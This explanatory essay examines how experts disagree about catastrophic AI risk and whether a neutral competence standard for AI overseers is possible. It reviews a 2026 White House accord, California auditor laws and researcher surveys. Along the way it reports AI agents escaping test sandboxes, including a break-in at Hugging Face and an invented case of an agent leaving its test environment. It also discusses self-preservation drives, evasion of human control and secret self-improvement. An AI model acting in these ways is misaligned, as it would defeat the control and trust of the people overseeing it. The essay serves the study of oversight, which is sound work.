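# Expert disagreement about AI risk and the search for a neutral competence standard

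## What is a competence standard for AI risk oversight, and what would make it neutral?

A competence standard is a stated set of knowledge, skills and conduct that a person must show before others accept them as qualified. Medicine and accountancy have long had such standards. The people who check how artificial intelligence (AI) companies handle risk have no settled standard, and legislators and company boards have only recently begun to look for one. Prominent AI researchers disagree about what the risks are: some think advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, while others dismiss the idea. Whoever writes the standard may therefore find that any definition of competence favours one camp.

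Here, an overseer is a person whose job is to check how an AI developer handles risk. This chiefly means company directors, but also outside auditors and evaluators. Certification is an organization's formal finding that a person meets a competence standard. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, from an incident with mass casualties to human extinction. The concerned are experts who rate that risk high, and the sceptics are experts who rate it very low or reject the question.

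### What an overseer does

Board overseers rarely test anything themselves. They read others' reports, ask about what is missing, and decide whether the evidence supports the company's next planned step.

Take an invented case. A developer wants to release a new agent, that is, a model that acts on its own through software tools. In 3 of 200 test runs the agent reached a computer outside its test environment. The engineers changed a filter, ran the test another 50 times, saw no further escape and reported the fault as fixed. (The case is invented but not far-fetched: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed testing incidents of this general kind in 2026, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.)

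A director who receives the engineers' report will want to know who ran the tests and whether the agent had the same tools in both rounds. She should also notice that 50 clean runs are weak evidence that the fault is fixed. If the fault still occurs at the old rate of 1.5%, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escape in 50 runs is about 47% (0.985^50). It would take about 200 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. She can then ask for more runs, postpone the release, or accept the risk and record why.

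### Knowledge, skill, conduct and belief

A standard could demand four different things of this director: knowledge, skill, conduct and belief. Knowledge includes what a test environment is, what the agent could do once outside it, and which incidents the law obliges the company to report. Skill is the ability to use that knowledge, such as seeing that 50 runs are too few. Conduct includes declaring that she owns shares in a supplier, reading the papers before the meeting, and holding to her objection when the chief executive wants to launch on Friday. Belief is her view on the contested question itself. She might think that an agent leaving its test environment is an early sign of systems that people will fail to control, or that it is an ordinary software fault.

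A standard that covers only knowledge, skill and conduct is less neutral than it seems, because a requirement listed under one of those headings can still depend on belief. It seems neutral because two directors who disagree completely about what the escape means for the future can both calculate the 47%.

Bias usually enters a competence standard through the verb "to know", because people can only know what is true. A syllabus that requires candidates to "understand that advanced systems may come to escape human control" therefore treats that claim as true. A sceptic could, however, "explain why some researchers expect advanced systems to escape human control" without accepting the claim. Skill requirements have the same weakness. If candidates must rank a system's risks by seriousness, the examiner needs a ranking to mark them against. A conduct requirement to "take catastrophic risk seriously"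 could mean reading the arguments carefully or accepting them.

### The White House accord

The question of who is qualified became practical on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The accord is a two-page voluntary statement, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

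The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend), empower an internal team to check whether the controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of its board. The last two layers create overseers. In the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The committee is to oversee the internal teams and the auditors, receive their reports, and ensure that someone remedies whatever they find. The clause on the committee requires it to be independent but doesn't specify what its members should know or be able to do.

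The accord also does not define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from minimum qualifications for assessors, but she is right about the omission. She also makes a point that applies to both the concerned and the sceptics: technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background alone qualifies a person to assess a whole AI system.

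The accord leaves these gaps to the companies. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they agree on qualifications for overseers, they will be deciding who is qualified to oversee them.

The text is only slightly more definite about the risks themselves. The clause on internal controls mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. It introduces the first three with the words "areas like", which leaves the list open. A director could check for every item on the list regardless of whether they find talk of human extinction absurd or worry deeply about it.

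### California's laws on AI auditors

California had already gone further on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, describes a two-tier system, with a register that every AI auditor must join and a voluntary grade above it.

SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency may designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the agency to decide most of what that expertise consists of. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at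 a minimum, whether applicants engage people with "sufficient technical expertise", but the statute does not specify what the expertise must be sufficient for.

It is much more precise about independence. A designated organisation may accept a fee at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The organisation must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Developers do not have to hire such an organisation, but a court hearing a claim for harm from an AI system may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

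Neutrality depends partly on who sits in the working groups that the agency must convene to help identify standards and criteria. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", a term the statute does not define. It might not cover a professor of machine learning who has spent years arguing that catastrophic risk from AI is a fantasy. If the agency decides that it does not, sceptics will have fewer places in the groups.

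AB 1405 sets the rules for all other AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which is narrower than judging how dangerous a model is. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the people on an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to perform it competently, so a team can meet the requirement even if no single member does. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which is sensible because the field has few.

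Here too, the detailed rules are about conduct. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work. No one may take part in an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Every report must describe the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the auditor's access. On assurance engagements, licensed accountants satisfy the independence and competence rules by complying with their own profession's standards, which include a general duty of professional competence. They therefore meet the competence rule through an accountancy standard instead of one about AI.

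Both statutes set precise rules for conduct but loose requirements for knowledge. One reason may be that legislators can forbid conflicts of interest without having an opinion about which AI systems are dangerous.

The agency will soon have to define "sufficient technical expertise". The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, requires it to publish the criteria for designation by 1 May 2027 (the statute gave it until January 2028) and open the register by 1 December 2027, about a year early. The order also called for recommendations on further law, which the agency published on 16 November after consulting a panel of four outside experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they include a licence for independent verification organisations, which the state could revoke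 from those that lack independence or technical expertise. They also include the idea that state officials, rather than the companies, might assign evaluators to their work. A staff member of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the 1 May deadline already binds the agency.

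### Whether boards need AI experts at all

Some corporate lawyers would require directors to know little about AI. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advise boards to think twice before appointing a director as the AI expert. They argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualities a public company needs in a director, and that those few often own shares in AI companies or do business with AI suppliers. An expert may also make the rest of the board less effective, because the other directors may defer to the expert, stop challenging management and lose their reason to learn the subject. They also think that only a very small percentage of companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board.

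AI developers obviously belong to that small percentage, so the last argument does not help the accord's signatories. But deference is more worrying when experts are divided. A board with only one AI expert hears one side of the dispute from a colleague it has no way to contradict, and may take that side without discussing it.

Lawyers offer an alternative, which is for directors to rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs many large American companies, makes a director "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on officers, employees or outside experts. Someone must have selected the experts with reasonable care on the company's behalf, and she must reasonably believe that the matter lies within their competence. This works well on most subjects. A director need not understand pension mathematics if she can find a reputable actuary, since another reputable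 actuary would tell her much the same. On catastrophic risk from AI, she may get opposite advice depending on which expert she asks. The most readily available officer, the head of technology, is also one of the people whose work she is supposed to check. Section 141(e) gives her a defence against liability but does not establish which adviser is competent, so the question of a competence standard now applies to the adviser instead of the director.

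Gesser and his colleagues write that every director should have at least "baseline AI literacy", supported by regular reports from management and teaching from outside advisers. This is also a competence standard, though a low one, and somebody has to decide what it includes.

### Neutral in aim and neutral in effect

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of neutrality that help explain what neutrality would mean for those contents. In *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), he considered the common liberal view that a government should be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. Neutrality of consequences requires that policy help or hinder every way of life to the same degree. Neutrality of justification requires only that the government never defend a policy by claiming that one way of life is better than another. A policy can easily be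 neutral in the second sense but not the first. If a state protects freedom of worship for reasons that don't depend on the truth of any creed, some churches will still fill and others empty. Kymlicka argued that liberals such as John Rawls want neutrality of justification and do not object to unequal results of this kind.

An examination for overseers can likewise be neutral in aim, in effect, or both. It is neutral in aim if its design and justification don't depend on either the concerned or the sceptical view of AI risk. It is neutral in effect if equally able people from both sides pass at the same rate.

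The words "equally able" depart from Kymlicka, and an example shows why they matter. Suppose that 100 people from each side sit the examination, and that 80 from one side and 60 from the other are able to do the job. An examination that passes exactly those 140 is neutral in effect, although the pass rates are 80% and 60%. An examination that passes 70 from each side is worse, even though it looks fairer, because it fails at least ten able people from the first side and passes at least ten from the second who are not able. Unless its results are unrelated to ability, it treats equally able people differently depending on their side.

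Consider how this works out for single questions. The invented case of the agent supplies one that is neutral in both senses:

> An agent left its test environment in 3 of 200 runs. After a change to a filter, it left it in none of 50 runs. How strong is the evidence that the change worked?

The answer turns on arithmetic and a little thought about test conditions, and nothing in it depends on what one expects of AI in the long run. Compare a question that is neutral in aim and probably not in effect:

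> Distinguish outer from inner misalignment, and give an example of each.

Outer misalignment occurs when a training objective fails to capture what the designers wanted, and inner misalignment occurs when a system learns a goal other than the objective it was trained on. An examiner could include a question about these terms simply because they appear in the safety reports that overseers read. But the terms come from the writing of people worried about AI risk. A sceptic who has spent twenty years finding badly specified objectives and failures of generalisation in working systems may know both problems well and still lose marks for not knowing their names. An exam full of questions about fault records and industrial safety codes would instead favour people who think of AI as one more engineered product.

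A question that is not neutral even in aim is easier to spot:

> Explain why a system more capable than its makers would probably escape their control.

An exam could ask candidates to explain why fears of human extinction from AI are justified, or why they are a distraction. Either question could be neutral in effect, since a well-read sceptic can give the expected answer to the first without believing it and may score as well as anyone. But both questions are open to the objection that the examining body is endorsing a disputed claim, even if sceptics and believers pass at the same rate.

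An examining body therefore has to check both its aims and the effects of its questions. It can check its aims by reading the questions and the reasons for them. It can learn the effects only by analysing candidates' results statistically, which requires a measure of ability that does not already favour one side. The question about misalignment shows why such a measure is hard to find. If overseers need the vocabulary to read the reports they receive, a sceptic who lacks it is to that extent less able and deserves to lose the marks. But if a glossary would be enough, the question tests whether candidates belong to a particular group.

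### What an overseer must know

Competence depends on the task, and an overseer's task is to check how a company handles risks. A standard for what she must know therefore apparently has to specify which risks there are, and experts disagree about that.

Leaving the disputed risks out of the syllabus does not obviously make the standard neutral. Sceptics can object to including the loss of human control over AI, on the grounds that the examining body has given credibility to speculation and taken limited teaching time away from fraud, discrimination and ordinary security. But if the syllabus omits it, people worried about that risk can object that the body now certifies people who would not recognise the gravest danger if it appeared in a quarterly report.

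SB 813 moved from one position towards the other on its way through the legislature. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required a private body seeking to certify AI models to explain its approach to a list of "high-impact risks". These were cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and the autonomy and exfiltration of models (their removal from the developer's control). The enacted law has no such list. Instead, the applicant proposes methods for assessing risk and the agency decides whether they are good enough, which leaves the dispute to an official. Suppose an applicant has excellent methods for testing a model's ability to attack computer networks but none for detecting whether it might evade human control. A concerned official and a sceptical one could read the same application and disagree in good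 faith about whether the applicant's expertise is "sufficient".

The November recommendations would make the choice harder to avoid. They would allow the state to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Licensed organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. If the legislature adopts them, an organisation that cannot assess such evidence will be hard to call competent, whatever its staff think of the underlying theory.

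The argument has a gap, though, because requiring overseers to know about a risk does not imply that the risk is real. People often have good reason to study claims they reject. A sceptic could become a better overseer by learning what the concerned fear, what evidence they offer and what would count against it, and the concerned could do the same with the sceptics' case. A standard might require this of everyone without endorsing either side. It would still need some test of which claims deserve study, since no syllabus has room for every fear about AI. Judging a claim worth studying is weaker than judging it true, but it is still a judgement about the risks, and the people who make it will have views of their own.

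## How far apart are the experts, and what do they disagree about?

In the autumn of 2026, some experts thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone unless governments or companies slowed its development, while others dismissed the question as science fiction. Judging by surveys, most AI researchers hold neither view.

### The concerned

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. On 9 September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume it is as low as 1%. But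 if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, he has no obvious ground for ruling out 1%.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton has since replied in an interview with *The Guardian*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. Nobody, he said, would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. This time he put the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%.

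Yoshua Bengio, who shared the same Turing Award and chairs the International AI Safety Report, makes his case without giving a percentage. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his evidence to Canada's House of Commons in March 2026. He told members that nobody should deploy models that people could turn against us or that could evade human control, and that such models were on the horizon. He worries most about agency, the ability of systems to act instead of only answering questions.

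Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a stronger but conditional claim. He and Nate Soares argue in a book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. They think AI will not stop at the human level, and that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals its makers specified in training will no longer matter. They add that engineers cannot inspect the system's plans, because they grow neural networks instead of designing them.

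Current and former researchers at the AI companies have also given figures, three of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable, because their time frames differ and Williams's estimate is conditional.

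They also can't be treated as typical of the companies. Irving was one of twelve current and former employees whom Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed for a film series. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams were overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

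### The sceptics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 prize with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research. He told *Fortune* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), which reports the interview, also covers the July episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did what their operators had asked, and the operators had put them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) that leaked.

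LeCun gave a more general reason in Seoul on 12 October. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, also reports him as saying that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if the right safety standards are in place, which is a big condition. LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction, but he does not claim that AI companies run their systems safely, and the evidence from July suggests he thinks some of them do it badly.

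LeCun has a commercial interest in the matter too. De Agostini (2026) explains in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun's new company is working on an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and that he fears extinction less than he fears dominant firms shaping regulation to keep out rivals.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, refuses the question rather than giving a low estimate. When Cerf (2026) asked him about the threat from "superintelligence" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for *Libération*, he called it a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people occasionally discussing far-fetched things, but thinks it very harmful when such talk dominates public debate. He would rather study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. If asked on a form for the probability of human extinction,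 Jordan would presumably leave a blank or write zero, and an examiner who recorded either answer as "very low" would miss his objection to the question.

Some sceptics advise AI developers on risk. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he said that the arguments for doom "don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them useful for recruiting.

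### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a third position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean harmless or unimportant.

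On speed, they distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slow process of getting organisations to change how they work. A laboratory may double a model's score on a test within months, but a hospital that wants to use the model must still find out how it fails with real patients, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. Adoption tends to be slower for more dangerous uses.

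Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence is the wrong way to frame the problem. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that intelligence does not automatically bring power, and that people can withhold it from a system by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They take accidents, arms races, misuse and growing inequality seriously, but they regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence as speculative and don't believe anyone can estimate its probability well enough to base policy on the estimate.

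They therefore count as sceptics about extinction. But a director who shared their outlook would ask the engineers many questions about access rights and monitoring, unlike one who thought AI risk was a silly subject.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Statements to the press over-represent people with strong views. Surveys also reach people with weaker views. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016.

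*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how probable it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces both the figures and the question's wording. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

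Researchers in the same survey are hard to sort into optimists and pessimists. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, so the answers predate all the incidents of that summer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results. The median for extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen slightly to 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

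A team at University College London (UCL) got a very different result in the summer of 2024, when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, the team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) listed the survey's top concerns as misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Of the researchers surveyed, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

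The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets the lowest estimates of catastrophe. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel gave a 0.3% probability that, by 2030, AI would directly cause an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

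### Why the figures differ

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also looked ahead to 2030, and its experts' estimates were about 70 times as high as the forecasting panel's, largely because the two groups defined catastrophe differently. The panel's figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The MIT figures are from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the percentage is from NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

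| Survey | Harm that counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

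A forecaster can consistently give a 21.5% chance to AI causing $100 billion of damage, as a single bad hurricane can, and a 0.3% chance to AI killing a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Yet newspapers can call both numbers "the risk of an AI catastrophe".

The comparison with AI Impacts is less simple because its question had no deadline, which pushes estimates up, and included permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anybody. A researcher who expects AI to take lasting control of human affairs without killing many people should give AI Impacts a high estimate and the forecasting panel a low one.

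Wording affects forecasts even when the definitions look alike. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. As Portfolio notes, the survey team could not explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented faults of expert surveys. If rephrasing a question about jobs can shift estimates by half a century, a five-point difference in estimates of extinction risk deserves little weight.

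The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts result, although it looks like a refutation. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, because she has seen deepfakes and expects more of them. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries in much the same way. About 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, 46% is far above 3%. An open question records only what comes to mind first, while a list prompts people to worry about things they would not have brought up.

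Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks that such prompting spoils the AI Impacts surveys. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions, because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the published medians are too high. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and that even if those who dropped out were the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%. This reply covers only people who started the survey, so it doesn't account for those who, like Dietterich, declined to take it.

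In 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response from about 10%. Among 1,489 respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, which is about 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. Nobody knows what the other 90% think, and they may not all be sceptics. The survey drew on authors at six academic venues, where the companies building the most advanced models now publish less, so it probably missed some of the researchers who worry most.

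Selection can skew results much more than this. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The MIT panel was also unrepresentative of AI researchers. Nearly all of its 272 members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 46% listed AI pursuing its own goals among their areas of expertise, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a sensible way to find people who know the risks, but it leaves out those who looked into the subject and decided it did not merit two years of work.

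None of these surveys can establish who is right. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that forecasters normally earn trust by making precise predictions, setting a deadline and waiting. He calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check and may be able to learn from about larger losses.

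### Likelihood, timing, mechanism, severity and policy

The experts disagree about several things at once, and a single percentage doesn't show which. Estimates of likelihood usually combine a view about when very capable AI will arrive with a view about what it would then do. Suppose someone is 95% sure of Yudkowsky's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will build it by 2036. Her estimate of extinction from AI built by then is 9.5%, close to the figure Hinton called reasonable. Someone else might think superhuman AI is almost certain by 2036 but give humanity a 90% chance of surviving it. The two would report nearly the same number while disagreeing about both the timing and the danger.

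Much of the disagreement is about timing. Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come in ten or fewer, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel places more than half of the risk it sees this century after 2050.

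Experts fear both that people will use AI to kill and that AI will act against people by itself. Hinton mentions engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos a system could cause merely by talking to people. CityNews cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who concluded that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Their scenario for a biological attack still had humans carrying it out. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off much of the public argument, conceded that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Sceptics can fairly hold this against those who are worried, although a danger may be real before anyone can describe it in detail.

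The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an incident can leave expert disagreement largely unresolved. Hinton told *The Guardian* that agents escaping their sandbox and communicating with one another had been pure fantasy a few years earlier, and had now happened. LeCun, discussing the same agents, blamed the sandbox. They do not appear to dispute the facts, but they differ over whether better engineering would keep working against more capable systems.

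The experts also disagree about how severe a failure would be, and in particular whether people would get a second attempt. Hinton holds that they would not if AI goes wrong and takes over. LeCun's comparison with jets suggests that engineers would learn from failures and make the machines safer, though the history of jets includes many crashes. People can accept a fair amount of failure while safety standards improve if they think it will be recoverable, but they will not want to learn that way if they think it could be final.

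Experts' views about policy follow less closely from their views about risk than one might expect. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be ready to destroy data centres by air strike if a country broke limits on computing power. Hinton wants worldwide regulation, and LeCun opposes slowing development. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its source, over keeping the technology in a few hands. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents, whose median estimate was 10%, were asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of these, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced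 systems. Opinion may have changed since 2024, but people are also likely to answer a question about stopping dangerous work differently from one about optimism.

### What the sides agree on

Some of the experts who disagree have tried to write down what they agree on. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become more capable than the people who built them. Its outlook is very different from that of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Yet in November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*.

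They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that it will behave as a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI (roughly, a system that can match people at every kind of task). They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Much of their disagreement therefore comes down to whether it is likely to come soon. The *AI 2027* signatories acknowledged that it might not arrive this decade.

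Both teams also held in the statement that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical infrastructure. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to build the capacity to track what the industry is doing. They thought it would be bad for a company to let AI rapidly improve itself in secret, and that governments should watch for this, even though one team considers it a real possibility and the other doubts it.

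The text commits only the handful of authors who signed it. LeCun and Yudkowsky did not sign, and each would probably object to part of it. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling alignment unsolved. Yudkowsky would presumably find audits and incident reports far too weak for the danger he describes. But LeCun agrees with some of those worried about AI risk on a narrower point. He told *Fortune* that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had that same week named this as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

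## Do the experts disagree because some know less, or because they judge differently?

Suppose sceptics of AI risk fail an examination for overseers more often than people who are concerned about it. If they fail because they know less about the subject, the examination has correctly identified less able candidates and may still be neutral in effect. If they know just as much but weigh the evidence differently, it has selected for belief. The examining body can't tell which has happened from the pass rates alone, so it needs some idea of why experts disagree.

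### The case that sceptics know less

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 9% were AI safety researchers.

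Field asked them to rate nine statements about AI, and the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, thought we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and found talk of catastrophic risk overstated. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many people held views from both clusters. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least about 20% must have agreed with both statements.

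Respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence". This is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. A system built to run a warehouse and one built to prove theorems would both have a reason to stay switched on. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

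The people who knew the terms least also worried least. Another term was "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. If that is right, an examining body could fairly include the safety literature in its syllabus, and sceptics who studied it would become more concerned.

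### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared).

A correlation also can't show whether not knowing the term makes researchers less worried or being less worried keeps them from learning it. A researcher who doesn't know the term may be calm because she has never met the argument, or she may have heard the gist at a conference, thought it far-fetched and spent her reading time on something else. Few astronomers could define astrology's technical terms, but hardly anyone thinks this is why they reject it.

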